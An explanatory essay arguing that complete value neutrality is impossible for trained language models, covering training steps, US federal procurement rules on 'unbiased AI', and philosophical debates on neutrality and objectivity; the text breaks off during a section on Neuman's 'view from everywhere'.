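# Why complete value neutrality is impossible for trained language models

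## What neutrality means and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies tune these models into assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look things up, draft documents and think through decisions. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an assistant could be neutral, meaning that it favours no value and no side in any dispute. Since 2025 the US government has also asked for neutrality in the models it buys.

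Suppose someone asks a language model, "Should my city cap rents?" The reply can recommend a cap, recommend against one, set out arguments or decline to answer. If it sets out arguments, one of them has to come first. It can begin with the tenant who would otherwise have to move or with the builder who might now build somewhere else. It can use the term "rent control", "rent stabilisation" or "price controls on housing". It can report what economists have found about housing supply and omit the value to a family of staying near a school, or do the reverse. It can run to 80 words or 800, but a short reply still involves these choices because it leaves more out.

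In this report, a value is a standard people use to judge whether something is good, important or acceptable, such as security in one's home or an owner's freedom to set a price. A viewpoint is a position on a disputed question, and it usually mixes values with beliefs about facts. Two people can agree on how much building a rent cap would prevent and still disagree about whether to have one. Their disagreement is value-laden, meaning that it depends on values and not on evidence alone.

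*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Value neutrality is broader, because many values are not partisan, such as a preference for kind answers over blunt ones. A completely neutral model would favour no value and no contested viewpoint at any step of its making or in any output. Because a single exception would make a model not completely neutral, the impossibility of complete neutrality is easier to argue for than it sounds. But that conclusion by itself doesn't show how far from neutral a given model is.

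### Procedure, aim and effect

"Neutral" has at least three meanings in political philosophy, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) take the distinction from John Rawls, who was writing about states and citizens.

Procedural neutrality means applying the same rules to every side, whatever the result. An assistant meets this standard if it gives the three best-supported arguments on each side of every policy dispute, such as whether to cap rents.

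Neutrality of aim means not intending to promote one view over another. Fisher and colleagues quote Rawls's version, which forbids a government from doing anything "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is roughly a person's whole outlook on life and on right and wrong. A developer is neutral in aim about rent caps if nobody there set out to raise or lower users' support for them.

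Neutrality of effect means leaving no view stronger or weaker than it would otherwise be. An assistant would meet this standard if, after a year of conversations about rent, support for rent caps was exactly what it would have been without the assistant.

An assistant can easily be neutral in one of these three senses but not in another. A developer with no opinion on housing might build an assistant that gives both sides equal space. If most users had already heard the case for caps and few had heard the case against, the balanced answer would probably turn some of them against caps. The assistant would then be neutral in procedure and aim, but not in effect. A developer could also adopt a rule that looks even-handed, such as "cite only published economics", because it expects the rule to help one side. That would satisfy procedural neutrality but not neutrality of aim. According to Dai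 and Xiao, Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible and efforts to achieve it were futile.

Rawls wrote about the state, which can coerce people in a way that a chatbot cannot. Fisher and colleagues hold that the abstract points about whether neutrality is possible and desirable also apply to private AI developers. This seems right for the definitions, but they don't settle whether a private company owes anyone neutrality.

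### From collected text to an answer

Developers differ in the details and keep many of them secret, but the main steps are common to most assistants.

The developer first collects text. Its staff choose which websites to copy, which books and news archives to license, how much computer code to include and which languages to cover. People outside the company also affect the selection, since website owners can block the programs that copy pages and publishers can refuse to license their work.

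Engineers then filter the collected text, removing duplicates, spam, broken pages, and usually pornography and some other material. At this scale, they rely on automatic classifiers to sort good pages from bad. A typical classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference set of writing that the engineers consider good, and the pipeline drops pages that score below a cut-off. The engineers choose both the reference set and the cut-off. They also set the mixture, or how often each kind of text appears in training. For example, the training data may include an encyclopedia several times but only part of a forum.

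Pretraining comes next. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce a penalty,

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $x_t$ that actually came next. The penalty is large when that probability was low. Nobody at this stage writes down what the model should say about rents. Engineers choose the size of the model, the amount of training and the mixture, and whatever patterns the text contains about landlords and tenants do the rest. The product is a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. Given the question about capping rents, a base model might produce a newspaper column, an angry forum thread or five more questions from a school worksheet.

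Post-training turns the base model into one that answers requests. Usually, people hired by the developer, or increasingly other models, first write good replies to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate these replies. The writers decide what counts as a good reply to the rent question, within the developer's guidelines.

Tuning on preferences follows. A rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r$. In the standard set-up the scores are fitted so that

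$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

A reply that scores one point higher than its rival should thus win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The raters make the individual choices, but the developer recruits the raters, writes their instructions and decides what happens when they disagree.

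Much of this work now also relies on written rules about how the assistant should act, including what it should refuse, when it may give an opinion and how it should treat political disputes. The developer's employees draft these rules, sometimes with outside advice. Staff then turn them into instructions for raters, or have a model compare replies against them directly, as in Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. For a question like the one about rents, the rules may be the most specific decision anyone makes, because they can include a line about contested policy questions in general.

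After training a model, the developer writes a system prompt for its own app, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Other organizations that build on the model can write their own system prompts, so a tenants' union and a landlords' association could offer their members the same model with different instructions about rent caps. The developer and these organizations may also add filters that block certain requests or replies.

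The last step is sampling. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. Suppose that after "Rent caps mostly" the model gives 0.6 to "hurt" and 0.4 to "help", and ignore every other word. At temperature 1 the program writes "hurt" six times in ten. At 0.5 it squares the two numbers and rescales them, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31. At zero it writes "hurt" every time, so a mild tendency in the model becomes uniform in the answers. The developer or the business chooses the temperature. Fisher and colleagues point out that, because of the randomness at settings above zero, a model could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer to a particular user.

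### Three claims of different strength

"AI can't be neutral" can mean three things.

The claim that language models are not neutral can mean that today's models lean one way. Researchers test this by asking the models political questions and measuring which way the answers lean. Because the claim is about particular products at a particular time, a new release could make it false.

The claim that neutrality is impossible can mean that no feasible model could be completely neutral, because nobody who works with human text, human raters and a finite budget can remove every bias. Fisher and colleagues call this technical impossibility and trace it mainly to training data and the people involved in RLHF. But they say only that the obstacle holds "currently", and they treat the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research problem. Better engineering might therefore solve it, so "impossible"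 is a strong label for this part of their case.

"Impossible" can also mean that no conceivable model could be completely neutral, even with perfect data and unlimited money, because nothing would count as the neutral answer. Fisher and colleagues also defend this claim, on philosophical grounds, and distinguish it from the claim that neutrality is technically impossible.

If no conceivable model could be completely neutral, then no feasible one could be either, but a neutral model could be conceivable without being feasible. Finding that today's models lean left or right does not rule out building a neutral one next year. Nor does impossibility imply a lean in any particular direction, since a model might favour tenants on one question and landlords on the next, and average out near the middle. So neither a screenshot of a chatbot praising one politician nor a developer's announcement that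 its new model scores as more balanced is evidence about whether complete neutrality is conceivable.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless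 the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The rule for developers mostly requires neutrality of aim, because it concerns what they do "intentionally". Aim is also the hardest kind of neutrality for a buyer to check, since, as Fisher and colleagues observe, outsiders can never fully establish what a decision-maker intended. The order offers a way round this, because vendors can comply by being open about ideological judgements through disclosure of system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A model with a declared slant could therefore pass, at least on paper. The order also names one family of ideas, DEI, as a threat to reliable AI and names no opposing one, which critics can fairly call a viewpoint of its own.

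The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 11, 2025) gives agencies detailed guidance. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". In every request for bids on a language model, agencies must now ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, its system or its data, resources for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. They can also ask about most of the steps in making the model, including pretraining and post-training, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and changes by resellers. Another optional request is for the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, which come closer to checking procedure than aim. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies.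 The memo isn't binding for national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts too weakly. The memo's text supports both objections. The bias results it mentions come from the vendor, and agencies must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them.

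Agencies have since carried out the policy unevenly. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put the memo into effect at the department in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause that included "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

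The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA dropped most mentions of the principles, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models itself for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. These tests examine what a model produces, whatever its developer intended, but the clause does not settle what they should look for. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, saw the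 retreat as a sign of how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually.

The order still stands. In a memo of October 20, 2026, the Pentagon told acquisition officials that compliance with the order and the budget office's guidance is mandatory, and gave them contract templates they can adapt, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. GSA's clause has yet to go through formal rulemaking, the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so its wording may change again.

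## The case that complete neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues make their philosophical case in a few paragraphs of prose and lean on earlier writers who were arguing about governments. In numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A model that receives a contested question has to do something with it: back a side, take a middle position, set out several views or decline to answer.
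2. Backing a side favours that side.
3. A middle position is also a position, so taking it favours the people who hold it.
4. Setting out several views takes a rule about which views to include and how much room each one gets, and any such rule rests on values that some people reject.
5. Declining to answer helps whichever side is already stronger.
6. So whatever the model does, it favours some value or viewpoint.
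7. A completely neutral model would favour none, so no model that receives contested questions can be completely neutral.

A model that backs one side of a dispute is clearly not neutral. Whether complete neutrality is impossible therefore depends on whether a model can be neutral by taking a middle position, setting out several views or staying silent.

### The middle position

Fisher and colleagues point out that moderates hold a political position too. Someone who wants to limit rent increases to 5% a year disagrees both with people who want a freeze and with people who want no limit. An assistant that recommended 5% would be taking that person's side.

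Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, makes a similar point with a numerical example. Suppose the state must choose how much of a good to supply. Person A wants −4 units and person B wants 6. Supplying 1 is neutral between them because it is 5 away from what each wants. If a third person, C, wants 1, the average is still 1, but supplying that amount gives C exactly what C wants and leaves A and B 5 units away. No other amount is neutral either, because only 1 is equally far from what A and B want. Iwasa concludes that when many people want different amounts, the chance that a neutral amount exists is almost zero.

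The example uses a single scale. If people differed on two questions, such as how tight the cap should be and how many flats it should cover, there would usually be a position equally far from three people's views, but usually not one equally far from four. Measuring those distances would also require someone to decide how many flats count for as much as one percentage point of rent.

Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000, but this works only if distances are compared as ratios. At 1,000, the three people are 1,004, 994 and 999 units away, which is nearly equal in proportion. But the gap between the best and worst placed is 10 units, compared with 5 when the state supplies 1. So even whether one policy is closer to neutral than another depends on how distance is measured.

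Readers of Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) also disagree about whether neutrality can be approximated. Fisher and colleagues take from it the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways of approximating it. Iwasa reads the book as showing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. Raz's heading for the discussion is "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", which does not rule out looser kinds.

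### Setting out several views

An assistant can describe the range of opinion and leave the choice to the user instead of naming a single figure. Fisher and colleagues answer that this kind of neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility, a point they take from Rawls. For example, an assistant that describes every religion respectfully goes against the view of a person who thinks false religions deserve no hearing. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who sees neutral politics as one conception of politics among many, including theocratic and Stalinist ones. Anyone who argues for it has to take a side against the others.

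A developer may also treat both sides equally because of a value other than tolerance. Raz distinguished people who treat both sides equally because they think they should from people who do so as a by-product of something else. A developer might give both sides equal room only because it wants to sell to both, but it has still put sales ahead of other goals, such as telling users which side it believes is right.

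An even-handed rule also needs a list of views to apply to. Suppose a city is about to vote on short-term holiday lets, and a user asks an assistant about a ban. The developer's rule is equal space for every option, and the answer is 600 words long. If the options are "ban" and "no ban", the ban gets 300 words. If they are "ban", "regulate" and "leave alone", it gets 200. Someone could then split the ban into "ban everywhere" and "ban in the centre only", which makes four options and brings bans back up to 300 words. In general, if $m$ of the $n$ options on the list are bans, then bans get a share of

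$$\frac{m}{n},$$

and whoever writes the list can bring that share as close as they like to any figure between 0 and 1. The developer has kept the rule perfectly in every version.

There are sensible ways to choose the list of options, but each favours somebody. The assistant could follow the user's wording, so that "Should we ban holiday lets?" gets two options and "What should we do about holiday lets?" gets three. This would give more room to whichever campaign got its phrasing into common use. The developer could instead allot space by public support, but it would have to decide whether to count residents or everyone who owns a flat in the area. Unpopular views would also get the least room, and people who hold them would be unlikely to call that neutral. If the developer allotted space by strength of evidence, it would have to decide how to score a claim like "people have a right to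 let out their own homes". More data would not settle this, because a developer who knew every fact about the vote would still have to choose how to divide the space.

### Silence

Fisher and colleagues cite Iwasa for the claim that taking no action favours the stronger side. Iwasa discusses a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally.

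On Raz's own reading of this example, the father who stays out is neutral, and his neutrality is unfair to the younger child. If he is right, silence can be neutral even when it lets the strong win, so the example does not support the claim about silence as it seems to.

Raz's example of Uruguay supports Fisher and colleagues' argument better. Uruguay had no commercial or other relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have supplied a commodity that both could use but only one lacked. If withholding the commodity hinders that country, Uruguay has to start shipping it to be neutral. Yet on the ordinary understanding, a country breaks its neutrality when it starts sending militarily useful goods to one side during a war. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares its conduct. In Iwasa's account, Raz held that there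 are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski disagreed, arguing that the right baseline is what both sides could rationally expect. Neither army was counting on Uruguay, so it hindered neither by staying out. Iwasa answers that rational expectations differ with people's assumptions, even when the circumstances are the same.

Suppose an assistant declines to discuss the vote on holiday lets. This changes nothing compared with a city that has no assistant, but if the alternative is an assistant that answers, refusing helps the campaign with the bigger advertising budget, because voters who would have asked the assistant now hear mostly from that campaign. Under Sadurski's test, the first comparison might be the right one when assistants are new, and the second once people rely on them. Refusing can also help the weaker side,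 if the assistant would otherwise have repeated the majority's opinion.

So the premise about silence is too strong as stated, because declining favours someone on some baselines and nobody on others. A model that declines contested questions must also decide which questions are contested, and people disagree about that. A model that refused every request would avoid this problem but would be useless.

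### Three kinds of neutrality in one case

Procedural neutrality, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect can conflict in the vote on holiday lets. Suppose 60% of the assistant's users favour the ban, largely because they have seen its supporters' advertisements. The developer has no opinion on the ban. Its assistant presents two arguments of equal length for each side, and after a month support among users has dropped to 52%. The developer was neutral in procedure and aim, but its assistant reduced support for the ban by eight percentage points.

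To bring support back to 60%, the developer would have to give the ban's supporters extra room, which breaks the equal rule. The developer would also be aiming to raise support for the ban, which neutrality of aim forbids.

A neutral aim can also lead to a procedure that isn't neutral. The developer, still with no opinion, might tell the assistant to side with the majority because that brings fewer complaints. The aim is neutral because nobody at the company wants the ban to win, but the assistant still treats the two sides unequally. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), describes the same gap with an official state church. Legislators may have no idea whether its teachings are true and give it a privileged position only because they think this will make citizens respect the state. Their policy favors one religion even though their intention is neutral.

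Patten judges a state's neutrality by whether its policy gives rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents play softball and few play cricket, so softball flourishes and the cricketers never find enough players for a game. Patten counts the town as neutral because it gave both groups the same rights, but someone who judges neutrality by effects would disagree.

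Dai and Xiao report Rawls's view that no one can satisfy all three kinds of neutrality together. The holiday-let case supports a slightly weaker claim, that they can conflict. If the balanced answers had left support at 60%, the first developer would have satisfied all three. When they conflict, the developer can't tell from the word "neutral" which to give up. According to *Neutrality, Political*, the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the deeper values that justify neutrality. Rawls dismissed neutrality of effect, but Clarke (2014) defends a version of it in *Consequential Neutrality Revivified*.

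### Verification and chance

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody could show that a system was neutral, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. They draw on a 2014 essay collection edited by Roberto Merrill and Daniel Weinstock for this point.

Researchers could reduce the uncertainty about effects by giving the assistant to a random half of a group of voters and comparing the two halves a month later, although this would miss any effect on the neighbours those voters talked to. Intentions are harder to check, but a developer can have no wish to influence the vote even if no one can confirm it. The difficulty of checking is a good reason to distrust a certificate of complete neutrality, but it isn't evidence that neutrality is impossible.

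The point about averages has a similar limit. Suppose every answer about holiday lets leans either towards the ban ($s=+1$) or against it ($s=-1$), with equal probability. Then

$$E[s]=0 \quad\text{but}\quad E[|s|]=1.$$

A model that chooses at random between two opposite slants can be neutral on average, yet each of a thousand users who ask once gets a slanted answer, about half of them in each direction. An average can therefore hide slant, but this doesn't show that slant is unavoidable, because a model could choose at random among balanced answers if balanced answers existed. The arguments about the middle and the list of options address whether they do.

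### Objections to the argument

Most people who ask for neutrality do not want a model to be neutral about everything. A football referee should be neutral between the teams but not about whether players may pick up the ball. Patten calls this kind of neutrality "downstream" of other values. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to stay friends with Sweden, which has stayed neutral. In Patten's own theory, the state should usually be neutral between ways of life because people should have a fair opportunity to pursue their own. The state need not be neutral toward ways of life that would deny others that opportunity.

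This answers the charge that neutrality contradicts itself because it rests on values. A person can consistently have a partisan reason for staying out of a fight. Patten shows that "neutrality rests on tolerance" does not imply "no one can be neutral between these two campaigns", though he does not try to defend complete neutrality.

Raz thought conflicts about how to live involve the whole of life, so anything useful to the parties is part of the conflict. Sadurski replied that people who disagree about banning obscene literature can still agree on which few laws the dispute concerns, and that the state can limit its neutrality to those laws. His reply seems right for holiday lets, where the campaigns are fighting over a handful of rules. It is less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people about money, grief and bringing up children.

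Another objection is that a value all the parties share favours none of them. Patten gives the example of a city fire service that protects a synagogue. This helps a religious group, but the city offers every other group the same protection, and presumably they all want it. Both campaigns likewise want voters to have the right polling date, so an assistant that gives it helps neither against the other. The premise that every rule rests on a value someone rejects is therefore false for some rules. But parties that share values tend to disagree when they have to rank them. Both campaigns may care about cheap housing and property rights, and disagree only about which matters more.

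A more awkward objection is that the impossibility of complete neutrality is true but trivial. An assistant that gives the right polling date favours accuracy over error. If that is enough to make it non-neutral, every dictionary and bus timetable would fail the test too, and a careful briefing would fail it just as a campaign leaflet would. Patten objects similarly to neutrality of effect, which counts almost no policy as neutral. For example, legal protection for basic freedoms makes it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers than if the law forced them to stay, and liberals don't think anyone deserves compensation for that.

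The triviality objection works against the claim that some value lies behind every choice, but not against the example of the list of options. Moving from two options to three takes 100 words away from the ban, and both campaigns would notice. The interesting version of the argument is therefore that many choices favour one side of a live dispute, and that any other choice the developer could make has the same problem.

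That version survives the objections, though with narrower premises than Fisher and colleagues use. Its premises are that a middle position takes a side, that setting out several views requires a division the parties themselves may contest, and that silence is neutral only relative to a baseline. These premises don't depend on the quality of the data or the engineering, so they support the claim that neutrality is impossible in principle for any useful model that deals with contested questions in general. They don't rule out neutrality on a single question whose parties agree about the options, the weight each option gets and the baseline. The points about verification and chance add only practical difficulties.

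### Resnik's argument from how models learn

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) makes a separate argument, based on engineering, that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of human text. To do this well, the model has to learn the patterns behind the text, including its writers' stereotypes. The training objective does not distinguish patterns that people may fairly rely on from those they may not.

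Resnik illustrates this with three facts about nurses in the United States today: they work in healthcare, they usually wear blue on the job, and most of them would wear a dress to a formal event. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two facts could have been otherwise. Using blue clothing to guess who is a nurse is harmless, but most people would object if a party guest used dresses and suits to guess which strangers were nurses. Resnik argues that a system that learns only from which words occur together treats all three as the same sort of fact.

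Resnik doubts that RLHF can remove the biases models learn in pretraining, partly because the raters' judgements replace one set of poorly understood biases with another, from a much smaller group of people. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. RLHF usually penalises a model for drifting too far from its earlier version, which keeps it close to the patterns it learned in pretraining. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that tuned models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly but still showed prejudice against speakers of African American dialect.

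The weakest step is the claim that models have no basis for telling the kinds of pattern apart. People write a great deal about which generalisations are unfair, so a model might learn the distinction from text. Resnik concedes that he can't prove otherwise. He asks anyone who thinks models do learn it for evidence beyond the models' own answers, since the dialect results suggest that a model can give good answers and still have a hidden bias. That request is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether models learn the distinction.

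Even if Resnik is right, harmful bias is not the same thing as a lack of neutrality. His definition compares a model's outputs when it uses everything in the input with its outputs when someone has removed the information that it would be wrong to use, such as a person's sex. The comparison is

$$D\big(P(o \mid r_f(a)) \,\|\, P(o \mid r_n(a))\big),$$

where $o$ is the output, $r_f(a)$ is the model's full representation of the input $a$, $r_n(a)$ is the version without the forbidden information, and $D$ measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. (Resnik prints the inverse of this quantity, which would make a model that ignored sex entirely count as infinitely biased, so the inversion looks like a slip.) Somebody has to decide what to leave out of $r_n(a)$, and that is a value judgement. A model with no harmful bias in this sense would be obeying a norm about which information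 to use.

Resnik accepts that his conclusion could change if developers trained on selected material, gave models evidence other than text, or stopped building one general-purpose model for everyone. His argument therefore supports the claim that complete neutrality is impossible in practice for current designs. He suggests building models that separate a word's fixed meaning from its usual associations, so that people could state rules about which information each inference may use. Those rules would express values, so a model that followed them perfectly might be much fairer to nurses but still not completely neutral.

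## The critique of the view from nowhere

Whoever wrote the rules that Resnik proposes would have their own background and opinions. Critics of supposedly neutral AI often make this point by saying that there is no "view from nowhere", meaning a description of the world that comes from no particular standpoint. The phrase is the title of a 1986 book in which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended objectivity, within limits. Most later writers have used it to name a mistake, though they disagree about what the mistake is.

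### Nagel on stepping back

Nagel had already set out the main idea in a series of lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979). People become more objective by stepping back from a view they hold and forming a new one that includes the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one can confirm or correct. Since people can repeat this step, objectivity comes in degrees.

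Physics is his main example of success. Someone looking at a red apple first realises that the apple causes the experience by acting on their eyes. They then notice that whatever causes the colour also affects other objects when nobody is looking, so it needn't resemble the colour. Finally they try to describe the apple without mentioning how it looks or tastes to anyone. A creature with quite different senses could share that description if it could follow the mathematics.

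A physical description leaves out what seeing red is like, and experiences are part of the world too. For minds, Nagel suggests another way of stepping back: thinking of one's own point of view as one among many, while still treating each as a point of view. He compares this to thinking of space as having no centre. He expects the method to go a long way but never to be complete, however powerful the intelligence using it, because "not all reality is objective".

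In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel asks how someone can reconcile the detached view with being a particular person in a particular place. He calls the subjectivity of consciousness "an irreducible feature of reality", in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), he also thinks that people cannot detach themselves completely from their own natures. Nagel therefore agrees with critics of neutrality that complete detachment is impossible, but he thinks that stepping back can still improve a view. For example, a developer might notice that its assistant always describes rent caps as an investor would, and add the tenant's side.

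### Haraway's "god trick" and Harding's strong objectivity

Two years after Nagel's book, Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, attacked what she called the "god trick" of "seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is a volume for the hundredth anniversary of the National Geographic Society, which presents pictures of the outer planets and of immune cells fighting viruses as if the reader were looking at them directly. But technicians had assembled the planet pictures from digital signals and enhanced the colours, and the cell pictures came from instruments such as scanning electron microscopes. Haraway concludes that no photograph is unmediated, since every instrument and every eye picks up some things and misses others.

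Haraway still wants objectivity. She argues that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", because others can hold someone accountable for a claim only if they know where that person is looking from. She is just as hostile to relativism, the idea that all standpoints are equally good, which she describes as "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She prefers to start from the standpoints of people with little power, but holds that these need critical examination too.

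The philosopher Sandra Harding gives a more exact account of how values can survive careful research. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, points out that when several teams repeat an experiment, values that differ between the teams tend to show up as differences in their results. A value that all the teams share doesn't show up. She makes the point in prose, but it also works as a simple equation. Suppose team $i$ reports

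$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the truth, $b$ is a distortion that every team shares and $e_i$ is the team's own error. If the individual errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of many reports approaches $\theta + b$. Adding more teams of the same kind makes the result look more reliable but does nothing about $b$.

Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to study themselves and their community as critically as they study their subject. They should also start from questions that arise in the lives of people at the margins of society. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, someone who starts from women's lives will notice that looking after children, the sick and the home is work, and will ask why women do most of it. Men whom this work freed for other things had tended to see it as part of nature. Harding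 holds that anyone can learn to ask such questions, and that the answers may lie outside the lives that prompted them.

Harding reports that some feminists wanted to abandon the notion of objectivity altogether. She keeps it because it distinguishes how the world is from how a group would like it to be. She rejects the idea that every belief is as true as its denial, and one of her counterexamples is the theory that women's wombs wander around their bodies when they take maths courses.

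Someone with different politics may well reject her claim that marginal lives make better starting points. The argument about shared distortions doesn't depend on that claim, because any outsider who lacks a distortion might expose it, whether they are poorer, richer or more religious than the researchers. The argument also applies to training assistants. If all of a developer's raters come from a similar background, their agreement that an answer about rent is balanced is weak evidence that it is.

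### Rosen on reporters without a view

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, used Nagel's phrase for a habit of American reporters. In *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (PressThink, 2011), he gives the example of Bill Keller of *The New York Times*, who thought the paper should not use the word "torture" because it would take sides between the US government and its critics. Rosen replies that "harsh interrogation" is no more objective and only seems to offer more protection against charges of bias. He also cites CNN's habit of "leaving it there" after two guests flatly contradict each other.

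Rosen objects to journalists who treat refusing to take sides as what makes them trustworthy. He says this differs from the usual complaint that nobody can be totally unbiased, so his criticism would hold even if reporters without opinions existed. When a reader commented that "objective" could also describe a detective who doesn't care who the killer turns out to be but cares about getting the right person, Rosen agreed that the word has more than one meaning. An assistant that gave two rival claims about the date of an election and stopped there would be even-handed, but that would be no reason to trust it more.

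### Where an assistant speaks from

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) applies Haraway's and Harding's ideas to language models. It starts with the word "bias", which means a deviation from some standard. When a program makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire, the law can supply the standard, and an auditor can change an applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. When someone asks an assistant for a poem or for its thoughts on holiday lets, there is no decision to audit and no agreed answer to compare the reply with. People still call the reply biased, without saying what standard it deviates from. The paper cites a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, which found that 82% gave no working definition of the term.

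Some websites, for example, require people to use their real names. An auditor could check whether such a rule rejects the names of one group more often than those of another. But the auditor would still be accepting somebody's definition of a real name and assuming that the website needs the rule at all.

Murray-Rust and colleagues would rather ask where a reply is "spoken from". They call this positionality, meaning the standpoint from which something is said and the commitments that come with it. They use the term because people treat models as speakers and often believe them more than they should. They don't think models are people or have lived experience.

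Their argument shows that a charge of bias is incomplete until the person making it names a standard, but people can name one. For example, a government buyer can require a model to treat matching prompts about two parties alike, and then measure how far it falls short. The new term, "position", also requires reference points, but nobody has to call any of them unbiased. Someone can say that a reply about rent caps is closer to the tenants' union's leaflet than to the landlords' without treating either leaflet, or the midpoint between them, as neutral.

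On this account, a model's position builds up in layers. The bottom layer is everything people have written, and the next is the corpus, the part that a developer collects. Fine-tuning, the system prompt, the application and finally the conversation each add another. A corpus changes slowly, while a company can rewrite a system prompt at any time. Each layer inherits the material below it and may hide that material without removing it. For example, when a user asks a model to play a character, the model's usual persona can persist underneath.

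At each layer, the paper distinguishes the makers' own position, the position they intend the system to have, and the position it enacts. One of its examples is C4, a large collection of web text. The makers of C4 intended to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and LGBTQ text, so the enacted position differed from the intended one. The makers' own position would include their sense of what a harmful page looks like.

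The same separation is useful for a finished assistant. Suppose most of a developer's staff rent flats in an expensive city and its written rules call for balance on housing policy, but its assistant nearly always opens with the economic case against rent caps. Someone who knew only about the staff might have guessed that the assistant would favour tenants, and someone who had read only the rules would have expected balance.

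A harder problem for the account is that the enacted position may not be stable. The paper cites an audit in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variation in a model's answers to a political test. This fits the paper's claim that users help to create a model's position. But it is also unclear which position a developer should answer for when the same model can take several, depending on the framing.

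### The view from everywhere

A model might avoid a single limited standpoint by taking in all of them. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, calls this the "view from everywhere". He starts from Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, race, sex, talents or religion, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. Critics object that real people can't forget who they are, and that someone who has to forget their race also has to forget what racism does to people.

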